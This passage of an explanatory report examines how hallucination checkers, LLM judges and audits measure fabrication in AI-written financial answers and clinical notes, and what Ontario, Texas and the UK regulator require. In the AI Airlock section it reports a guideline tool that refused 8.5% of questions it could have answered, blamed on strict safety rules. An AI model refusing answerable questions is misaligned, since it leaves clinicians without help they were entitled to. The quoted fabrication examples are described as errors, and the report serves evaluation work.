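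The 92% reduction comes from a different setting, in which the system releases only the 30% of answers that look safest. Of the 60 answers released out of 200, two (3.3%) were hallucinated. A detector that used entropy alone released 26 hallucinated answers out of 60 (43.3%), so the relative reduction is 92%. To achieve it, the system withheld 70% of all answers, including 42 of the 100 sound ones. With only two errors among 60 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate among released answers runs from about 1% to 11%.

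The entropy baseline was also no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50, probably because of the test design. Both answers in a pair share a question and evidence, and entropy is calculated from ten fresh answers, so it should be about the same for the sound answer and the altered one. Entropy could do better on errors that the model makes itself.

When the system released 90% of the answers, 44.4% of those were hallucinated, compared with 51.1% for the baseline, a reduction of only 13%. No detector could have done better, because with 100 hallucinated answers among 200, withholding 20 leaves at least 80 among 180, or 44.4%. The reduction depends heavily on how many answers the system withholds and how many were hallucinated to begin with, so a bank cannot expect the 92% to hold for its own assistant.

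Singha calls the work a controlled mechanism study and acknowledges other limits. One measurement penalises contradictions with the evidence, and many of the test errors were created by introducing such contradictions, so it may work less well on natural errors. ECLIPSE requires the probability a model assigns to each word, which some commercial services do not provide. With estimated probabilities for Claude 3 Haiku, ECLIPSE's AUROC was 0.59.

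### Errors that a model repeats

Any method that looks for disagreement between answers will miss an error the model makes every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common such errors are. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 FinQA questions, and Wang generated eight more answers to each question in a large sample. Even when all eight agreed with the first, 15% to 23% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model.

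Wang then trained probes on the models' hidden states. Among these unanimous answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best signals from the models' outputs reached 0.55 to 0.63. Part of the probes' success may come from surface features of the text, because a probe on an untrained, randomly initialized network still scored about 0.63.

For one model, sending the most suspicious 20% of answers to a reviewer would catch 45% of the errors. About two-thirds of the reviewed answers would be wrong, so the review would be worthwhile. But this model was wrong on 30% of the questions, so about 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong. The probe also has to be retrained for each kind of question. Moving it between FinQA and another collection of questions about annual reports lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

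### How the studies made errors and set thresholds

| Study | Source of the errors | Share that is wrong | Rule for flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Models' own answers | 8% to 28% of claims, depending on type | Verdict of a trained model, tuned on 200 separate examples |
| Chen and colleagues | Written by a language model to order | 89% of answers | Yes-or-no verdict from an LLM judge |
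| Cho and colleagues | Small edits by two language models, reviewed by people | 50% of answers | Yes-or-no verdict from an LLM judge |
| Singha | Altered answers, checked by hand | 50% of answers | Best F1 on the training part of the data |
| Wang | Models' own answers | 30% to 40% of answers | The most suspicious 20% go to review |

None of these rules is based on an error rate that a bank would tolerate or on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Wang's rule comes closest to how a bank might work, because it is based on the number of answers staff have time to read. With a yes-or-no verdict there is no threshold to adjust, so a bank would have to change the prompt or the model and test again.

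Numerical tolerance is also a threshold. Wang accepts an answer within 2% of the correct value, which is reasonable for grading a model's calculations. In the revenue example, this rule would accept growth of 8.3%, 8.4% or 8.5%, and any revenue figure from about $404 million to $420 million. VeriFin's limit of half a unit in the last reported digit suits a published report better, because it would accept only 8.4% and $412 million.

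Some financial checks also average over claims. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) instructs its LLM judge to give a factuality score of 5 out of 5 to any answer with more than 90% of its claims supported. An answer with ten supported claims and the invented growth rate of 9.4% would therefore score 5.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Cho and colleagues also report an internal field test of a working financial chatbot in Korea. Human assessors read 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind. Financial experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, a category that includes wrongful refusals. Applying that proportion to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% across all the answers. This estimate assumes that the inspected answers were typical of those flagged and that the other 1,305 answers contained no hallucinations.

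The chatbot's errors differed from those in most tests. Only 22 of the 224 hallucinations (10%) were wrong numbers. Another 73 were invented details, and in 65 more cases the chatbot answered although the documents it retrieved did not contain the answer. A test made largely of altered figures would be a poor measure of how well a checker catches most of these errors. Nobody ran a checker on the chatbot's answers, so the field test cannot show how many of the errors a threshold would have stopped.

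In a four-week trial, 24 analysts at a financial firm used FinGround for 1,847 questions about 43 filings. They corrected 6.1% of its flags or verdicts as false positives and reported 27 missed hallucinations, about 15 of which involved calculations. The count includes only misses the analysts noticed, and the trial had no comparison group. Guo and colleagues present the results as design feedback. The analysts most valued explanations that showed the conflicting figures side by side, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer.

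The most recent evidence comes from *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it on 230 requests, mostly in Chinese, selected from the logs of a working service. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An automated audit checked each claim against everything the system had retrieved or calculated, then against outside evidence. The audit's judgments matched those of financial experts on about 92% of claims in both steps, roughly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

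Zhou and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if the system had no evidence for it and outside evidence refutes it. By this definition, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Much of the difference is due to long answers, which make more claims and so are more likely to include a hallucinated one. In one case, the retrieved data implied that a toy company's shares had fallen about 17% since January, but the answer reported a 16.6% rise.

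A strict grounding check would count every claim without evidence in the system's own records as a hallucination. In the audit, outside sources confirmed 43% to 91% of the claims such a check would flag. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination in only 0.9% of its answers, but 14.8% of its claims were true and ungrounded. In the 2020 study of news summaries, by contrast, over 90% of the additions were wrong. A claim's absence from the source has become a much weaker sign that it is false, at least for the best models on financial questions. A bank may still want to block ungrounded claims because neither its staff nor its customers can trace them to a document, but it would also block many true statements.

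No study described here scores a checker on live bank or adviser answers that experts have fully labelled. The studies also don't trace any financial loss to a fabrication that a checker missed, so a bank can only estimate the cost of each error from its own complaints and corrections.

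## Audits of AI-written clinical notes: how often fabrication occurs

A hospital choosing a threshold for a checker needs to know how often AI-written notes contain fabrications, because the share of the checker's flags that are correct depends on this base rate. Published rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and tasks, but researchers also counted different units and applied different standards.

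### Doctors checking every sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the 1.47% figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 ways of producing a note and generated 25 notes with each. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the 450 notes, mostly from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then searched the transcript for clinically relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

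| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |

There were nine times as many omissions as fabrications, although the omission rate was only a little more than twice the fabrication rate. This is because omissions were counted as a percentage of transcript sentences and fabrications as a percentage of note sentences, and the transcripts have far more sentences. Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely to cause harm, since 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications.

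The 1.47% figure is an average across very different methods. When GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts, the 25 resulting notes contained 54 fabrications, while one of the best methods produced three in 25 notes. In another of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves and made slightly more fabrications than the model but fewer omissions. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells a product that drafts clinical notes.

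### Real visits, emergency summaries and hospital records

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) examines notes from real visits at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which drafts a note from the recorded conversation, for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of these drafts and reported a fabrication in 41 (11.5%) and an omission in 64 (18%). In nine drafts (2.5%), the physician rated a fabrication 4 or 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5.

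The survey defined a hallucination as inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. It had a separate category for things someone said that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Physicians reported these errors in 33 drafts. A grounding check should flag both kinds of error, so the share of drafts with ungrounded content could be as high as 20.8%.

Even that may be too low. The physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and spent a median of 38 seconds on the form. The tests with planted errors showed that physicians miss many mistakes in AI drafts. The physicians in this trial had also volunteered, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

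Other hospitals have asked clinicians only for an overall rating. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 of their own notes for accuracy and gave 86.6% of them 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings don't give a fabrication rate, because a note with one invented dose might still get a 4.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's summaries of the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two trainee emergency doctors reviewed each summary. They found information absent from the original note in 42% of the summaries, contradictions of the note in 10% and omissions in 47%. They found no errors in 33%.

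The 42% is partly due to gaps in the notes, which came from a research database with identifying details removed. GPT-4 sometimes filled these gaps in, which accounted for 15 of the 48 fabrications that Williams and colleagues sorted by type. Without those 15, as few as 27% of the summaries would have contained a fabrication. The most dangerous fabrication also came from a gap. GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Most of the others were harmless, and the average harm score was 0.42 out of 7. A hospital's own notes would not have gaps where identifying details were removed, but recordings have inaudible words that a model could fill in the same way.

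The newest figure comes from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on a tool that summarizes patient records, made by the hospital records company Epic. An automated detector split 671 summaries from seven hospitals into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of them, according to a news report on the preprint, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

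Most of these flags had no human review. Physicians reviewed the detector's verdicts on 295 claims from five summaries and agreed with 97%. If that rate held for all the summaries, the true share of fabricated claims would be between about 9% and 15%, but five summaries are too few to rely on. The tool drew on, on average, only 5.8% of a patient's notes. A claim might be missing from those notes but present elsewhere in the record, and Yesil Science does not specify whether the detector searched only those notes or the whole record.

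### Sentences, claims and notes

Two of these audits reported rates of about 12%, but one is a share of notes and the other a share of claims. The table converts the published rates into fabrications per document.

| Audit | Published rate | Average per note or summary |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 |
| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% of notes | At least 0.12 |
| Williams and colleagues | 42% of summaries | About 0.5 |
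| Epic's tool, as reported by Yesil Science | 11.79% of claims | 7.1 |

The Epic tool's summaries had about 60 claims each, so a rate of 11.79% means about seven flagged claims in a typical summary. The rates of 1.47% and 42%, though far apart, correspond to almost the same number of fabrications per document.

If errors are independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means that a 20-sentence note has a 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%, chance of containing at least one fabrication. The notes in this audit averaged 29 sentences, which raises the chance to 35%. Major fabrications occur at a rate of 0.65% per sentence, so a 20-sentence note has about a 12% chance of containing at least one.

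Errors tend to cluster, so they affect a smaller share of notes than they would if they were independent. More than a quarter of the 191 fabrications that Asgari and colleagues found were in the 25 notes from the worst method. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore a rough guide, and a hospital that wants the rate per note should count the notes that contain fabrications.

Using the wrong unit for the base rate also gives the wrong precision. The checker in the earlier example of 10,000 sentences had a precision of 21% at a base rate of 1.47%, but its precision would be 71% at a base rate of 11.79%. A hospital that checks sentences but takes its base rate from a study of small claims could greatly overestimate the share of flags that are correct.

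### A census of three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that supplied the real notes for the team's test of omission checkers. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were British mock consultations with actors as patients, 45 were American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. No real patients were involved. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation and Scribes B and C produced one each, except for one consultation for which only Scribe C's note exists.

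The count had three steps.

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a specific type of error and once for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and Fox and colleagues kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each remaining candidate. If they disagreed, another OpenAI model decided. This left 618 verified errors.

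Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. The rate was 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the products, partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the others received recordings.

The 31.3% covers every kind of error, so it is an upper limit on the share of notes with a verified fabrication. Of the 618 errors, 181 were additions, 207 were incorrect details, such as a wrong dose or date, and 143 were omissions. The rest were misplaced or hard to classify. The total includes repeats because several searches could find the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors.

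Many of the errors are easy to overlook because the notes read normally:

- Scribes B and C recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor says that an examination would normally follow but is impossible by phone, and Scribe C's note describes the patient's rash as an examination finding.
- A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and Scribe B's note records an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
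- A doctor prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. Scribe B's note gives half that dose.
- A patient's name is inaudible, and Scribe C's note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.
- A doctor suggests a thumb splint, immediately changes the plan to a wrist brace, and Scribe A's note records the splint as applied.

The scribes had no patient record to supply a name or sex, so some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The share also varied with the consultations used. It was 43% for the British mock consultations but 14% for a small group of scripts whose author did not know what errors the team was looking for.

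To check the verdicts, one of the authors, a physician, reviewed 21 of the verified errors and upheld 20. An outside clinician reviewed 12 and upheld them all. However, the two also accepted as genuine all 13 candidates that the models had rejected and that Fox and colleagues had mixed in. It is unclear from this test whether the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

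The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that the physicians in California reported. The similarity may be a coincidence, because LLM judges often miss omissions and the physicians relied on memory.

Fox and colleagues did not compare the scribes with doctors, but they cite a scribe vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. If those rates are typical, a rule that allowed no fabrications would also fail many notes written by doctors. Fox and colleagues' employer, Composo, does not make a scribe, but it sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits if hospitals decide that scribes need checking.

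### How the review instruction changes the rate

The models in the census were told to reject a candidate error if there was any defensible reason to. Fox and colleagues tested the effect of this instruction by repeating the review on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. They used the same model, transcripts and settings but told the model to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

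| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The four reviews found an error in 28% to 97% of the same notes. Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidates verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. Switching models with the same instruction doubled the share of notes with an error. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference.

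The reviews measure different things, so none of these figures is the true rate. "Reject if defensible" comes closer to counting errors that are hard to dispute, while "keep if worth correcting" comes closer to counting everything a careful editor would change. For misplaced text, the models verified 4% of candidate errors under the first instruction and 89% under the second. Allergy information under the wrong heading, for example, is worth correcting, but a model told to look for a defence can argue that the information is still in the note.

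The instruction to reject also affects some dangerous errors. In the full census, the models verified 32% of candidates involving a wrong dose or measurement, which a reviewer can settle by comparing two numbers, but only 4.5% of those in which the note records a plan as done or a possibility as definite. Yet when Fox and colleagues grouped similar verified errors, two groups were of this second type, and 44 of the 46 errors in those groups were serious enough to change a patient's care. One note records a heart tracing as performed when the clinic had not yet booked it.

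Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%, so a company could truthfully advertise either rate.

### Clinical inference or fabrication?

A doctor's note normally contains conclusions that nobody said aloud. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fabrication rate depends on whether these conclusions count as supported. They work at Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software. A language model wrote notes from 100 anonymised consultations, and an LLM judge checked every claim in them under two sets of rules.

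The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal rules, which counted anything not explicitly stated in the transcript as a hallucination. The second set of rules allowed paraphrases, alternative drug names, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. Under these rules the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found.

The paper's sample consultation shows the problem with literal rules. A patient with burning stomach pain takes ibuprofen daily and has a father who had stomach problems. The doctor orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer disease", but the note lists it as a diagnosis. The literal judge flagged this, although a note without a working diagnosis would be less useful to the next doctor. It also flagged "lisinopril"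 because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. If a hospital blocked notes because of these flags, it would lose many good ones, and developers would have an incentive to make notes copy the transcript.

But Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril, so matching the two takes no clinical inference. Grounding, as ordinarily defined, already allows synonyms and paraphrases, so the literal rules were stricter than a sensible grounding check. Vachhani and colleagues also gave the second judge a medical knowledge base and a step-by-step procedure, and did not separate the effects of these changes. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore overstates how much depends on inference alone.

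The second set of rules can also allow invented findings. The sample note describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress", but nobody says this in the transcript. The judge accepted it as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs either. The same reasoning could justify recording a normal examination in the note of a telephone call. The judge also accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentions a referral. In the emergency department study, reviewers counted specialist follow-up as a fabrication if the original note did not mention it, and this was one of the most common types of fabrication.

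Other details in the sample note have no basis in the transcript. The note gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year). In the transcript, he says he smoked for about 15 years but never gives his age or how much he smoked. The paper does not report the judge's verdict on either detail. It lists two fabrications caught under both sets of rules, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the sample note.

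The judge's close match with human reviewers is weak evidence that it can replace them. As with FActScore, the two can disagree about individual claims and still have similar averages.

Abridge's separate labels for reasonable and questionable inferences offer hospitals a better approach than choosing between the two sets of rules, because the doctor who was in the room can quickly confirm or delete a diagnosis marked as inferred. An audit can also report inferences separately from fabrications. Examination findings, doses, test results and completed treatments should need direct support, because they record events that either happened or did not.

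### What a maximum rate has to specify

A contract that requires "a hallucination rate below 2%" is unclear unless it specifies whether the rate is per sentence or per note. The notes that Asgari and colleagues tested would pass per sentence but almost certainly fail per note. A per-note rate is easier for a clinic to interpret, because doctors sign whole notes, but it penalises longer notes. The contract could therefore also limit the number of fabrications per note.

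The limit on fabrication also has to specify severity. Physicians in California found a fabrication in 11.5% of drafts but a potentially serious one in only 2.5%.

Audit reports should describe the review standard in the most detail, including whether reviewers check notes against the recording alone or also the patient's record, how they treat inferences, who they are and what instructions they follow. The word "strict" is ambiguous because Fox and colleagues use it for an instruction that makes errors hard to prove and so lowers the reported rate, whereas a strict grounding standard makes claims hard to support and so raises it.

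A usable requirement might allow at most 3% of notes to contain a fabrication that could change diagnosis or treatment, as judged by two clinicians who have the recording and list reasonable inferences separately. Testing it would take a large sample. In California, 2.5% of 356 drafts contained serious fabrications, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.7%, so this result would not confirm that the scribe met the limit.

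A buyer comparing several products, as Ontario did when it tested 20 AI scribes, should use the same consultations and the same review standard for all of them. Fox and colleagues' automated review cost about $530 for 565 notes, so a buyer could afford to run it on every product. But they warn that 115 notes are too few to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

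## Procurement, enforcement and regulation: what authorities require

None of the health authorities described below, in Ontario, Texas, the UK and the US, sets a minimum grounding score or a maximum fabrication rate for AI-written text. Hospitals therefore have to decide how many errors to accept. The authorities do regulate how public bodies buy the software, what its makers may advertise, which products count as medical devices and who must check the output.

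### Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, and doctors have been able to buy from them since April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how the agency chose the vendors. Vendors first declared that their products met a list of requirements. Supply Ontario then scored each bid out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to pass.

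| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the total, and a presence in Ontario was worth nearly eight times as much. No criterion in this stage had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still pass. A vendor with the average total of 405 would have passed without its accuracy points. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls could still have finished with 407 points if it had full marks elsewhere.

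A points total can hide a single failure, just as an average of claim scores lets through the amlodipine note despite its invented dose. Giving accuracy more weight would have helped only a little. Even if accuracy had been worth 40 points, a vendor that scored zero on it could still have earned 510 points on the other criteria. A minimum score for accuracy would have excluded that vendor.

The accuracy points came from two simulated consultations. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings, and medical professionals judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete. They found three types of error:

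- Nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated content. Some notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found", which had no basis in the recordings.
- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so across both.

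Every approved system made at least one of these types of error. A statement that names the wrong drug is also ungrounded, so at least 12 of the 20 systems wrote something the recording did not support.

These are shares of systems, so they are a poor guide to how often a doctor would see a fabrication. Each of the nine systems that fabricated did so in one or both of its notes, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained a fabrication. Two notes per system are also too few to show that the other 11 don't fabricate, because a scribe that fabricates in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance of producing two without a fabrication.

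Vendors also generated the notes on their own premises instead of in front of the evaluators. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General warns that they could have processed each recording several times. If 30% of a scribe's notes contain a fabrication and the runs are independent, the chance that all five notes from five runs of a recording contain one is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A vendor could therefore almost always find a clean note to submit without editing it. The Auditor General does not report that any vendor did this.

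The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias in future AI purchases, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together already gave these criteria enough weight. It accepted minimum scores "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized", but did not mention a minimum for accuracy. A future vendor might therefore still pass with a score of zero for the accuracy of its notes.

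A minimum standard for accuracy would also need careful design. If Supply Ontario had required two notes free of all three types of error, it would have rejected all 20 vendors. A workable rule would require testing each scribe on many more consultations and set a separate limit for serious errors, such as a wrong drug.

The agency also accepted a recommendation for live demonstrations, although it promised only to "consider" them. OntarioMD, which supports doctors in their use of digital tools, had told doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario will look into whether future products can require this confirmation.

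Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the agency's reliance on vendors' own statements matters more than the hallucinations. Only nine of the 20 vendors supplied an independent security audit. Yet physicians heard that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor could reasonably have inferred from this that there was a standard for accurate notes.

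### The Texas settlement over an advertised rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same limit. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement after investigating these claims. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

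The state alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the company allegedly broke the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. The case therefore concerned advertising, and Texas did not set an acceptable rate of hallucination. A company that truthfully advertised a much higher rate, or advertised no rate, would not have made the same kind of claim.

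Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, that it "has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". Healthcare Dive reports that the company also stressed that it had signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", not a financial settlement. Neither side's position establishes the true rate.

The terms mainly govern what Pieces tells its customers. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must clearly define any metric it advertises. It can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figures, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the state can end it after one year on request.

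A definition matters because an error rate per sentence allows many more errors than the same rate per summary. The company also has to define "severe" and describe how reviewers looked for errors, because published rates vary greatly with the review standard.

If the advertised rate is per summary, the rule of three requires about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support it. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries for this check, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had generated more than 5.4 million. At the advertised rate, up to 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination.

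An automated checker could reduce the number of summaries people have to read. Suppose it flags 5% of summaries and catches 90% of severe hallucinations. The company would then need about 333,000 summaries, but people would read only the 17,000 or so that the checker flagged. Finding no severe hallucinations in those would support the claim. This works only if the 90% figure is right, so the company would first have to test the checker on many known severe errors. It would also need reviewers who reliably recognise such errors.

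For comparison, physicians in the California trial rated a fabrication as potentially serious in 2.5% of drafts, or 2,500 per 100,000. The figure from Pieces was so far from other published results that a buyer should have asked for the evidence, although the gap does not prove the figure wrong, because the products and definitions differ.

### The UK regulator's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI products and regulators study the problems that come up. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* covers the first round, including an experiment with an LLM judge.

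Philips was developing software that writes the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report, from the detailed findings. An LLM judge scored impressions from 0 to 10 on accuracy, clarity, groundedness and completeness. Two radiologists then looked at 70 impressions and recorded whether they agreed with each score, which gave 140 verdicts per measure.

| Measure | Verdicts that agreed with the judge |
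|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 (65%) |

The judge tended to lower an impression's groundedness score for leaving out a finding, even when everything in the impression came from the report. The radiologists counted the missing finding against completeness only. Under the judge's scoring, an amlodipine note with the correct dose but no mention of the swollen ankles would be poorly grounded. A hospital that blocked notes below a groundedness threshold would block this one, and staff would look for a fabrication when the problem was an omission.

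The Philips experiment measured agreement with scores, not the share of omissions caught, so it does not show that the judge was good at finding omissions, which LLM judges usually missed in the tests by Fox and colleagues. The judge also gave mostly high scores, often 9, which makes it hard to set a threshold that separates good impressions from bad ones. It rewarded impressions that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery. The MHRA suggests clearer definitions and guidance for judges, and stresses that the experiment was exploratory and does not imply a fault in the product.

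Another company, AutoMedica, tested an early version of SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from UK guidelines. It produced no hallucinations on 413 questions, while GPT-4o without the guidelines produced six major ones on 80. But SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 questions (8.5%) even though it had the necessary information, while GPT-4o answered all of its questions. The company attributed the refusals to strict safety rules. If authorities set only a maximum hallucination rate, a system could meet it by refusing questions it could have answered.

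The MHRA has discussed numerical limits on hallucination rates but has not adopted any. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a February 2025 meeting of clinicians, companies and regulators. Participants suggested that a manufacturer could agree an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitor it afterwards. They also wanted measures of severity, and some proposed ruling out unsupervised use where an error could be severe. The MHRA states that the report is not its formal policy.

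MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) adds that any threshold should matter clinically and that a test should be able to detect when a product crosses it. These conditions can conflict. A hospital might consider a rise in serious fabrications from 0.5% to 1% of notes important, but a monthly sample of 100 notes is far too small to detect it. With thousands of notes, a test could detect a change in wording that makes no difference to patients.

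### A summarizer with two cut-offs

NHS England used the second round of the Airlock to test a tool that summarizes hospital notes for clinicians to edit. Its account appears in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which participants wrote and which does not represent MHRA policy. NHS England reports that it had to choose its own acceptance thresholds and hallucination categories because existing guidance on planned changes to medical software has none for language models.

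One of its checks starts from the source, so it can detect omissions. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the two answers are in meaning. A score above 0.7 counts as strong agreement, and a score from 0.40 to 0.7 counts as a partial match. A person must review the summary if the score is below 0.40. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the score is 0.

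The cut-offs are a practical way to direct attention, but NHS England does not report what share of errors falls below 0.40. Measuring similarity in meaning is also a weak way to catch wrong numbers, so a summary with a wrong dose could score well above 0.7.

NHS England also used an LLM judge, which it had not yet calibrated. When NHS England summarized and scored the same notes 500 times, the groundedness score stayed at 1.0 while completeness varied widely. NHS England takes the constant score as a sign that the tool's safeguards worked. It could also mean that the judge could not detect small fabrications. Only a test with known errors could distinguish between these explanations.

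Another experiment showed how monitoring can miss a change. NHS England introduced an invented disease into the notes halfway through a four-week period, and the scores did not change. The summarizing model could infer enough from the surrounding text to write about the disease, and the judge model had no information about the disease either. The completeness score fell only after the testers removed symptoms and other context from the notes.

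Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.6 made the summaries more complete but less readable. The change showed up in the scores, but people had to read examples to work out what had happened. A hospital monitoring only a groundedness score would have seen no difference.

Tortus AI, the company behind the audit that found fabrications in 1.47% of sentences, tested a system that looks for hallucinations in its scribe's notes and removes them. The share of text passages that went beyond the product's intended purpose fell from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones. The remaining share was more than four times as high in real consultations, which is a good reason to set thresholds using real notes.

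### Scribes in England: the clinician as safeguard

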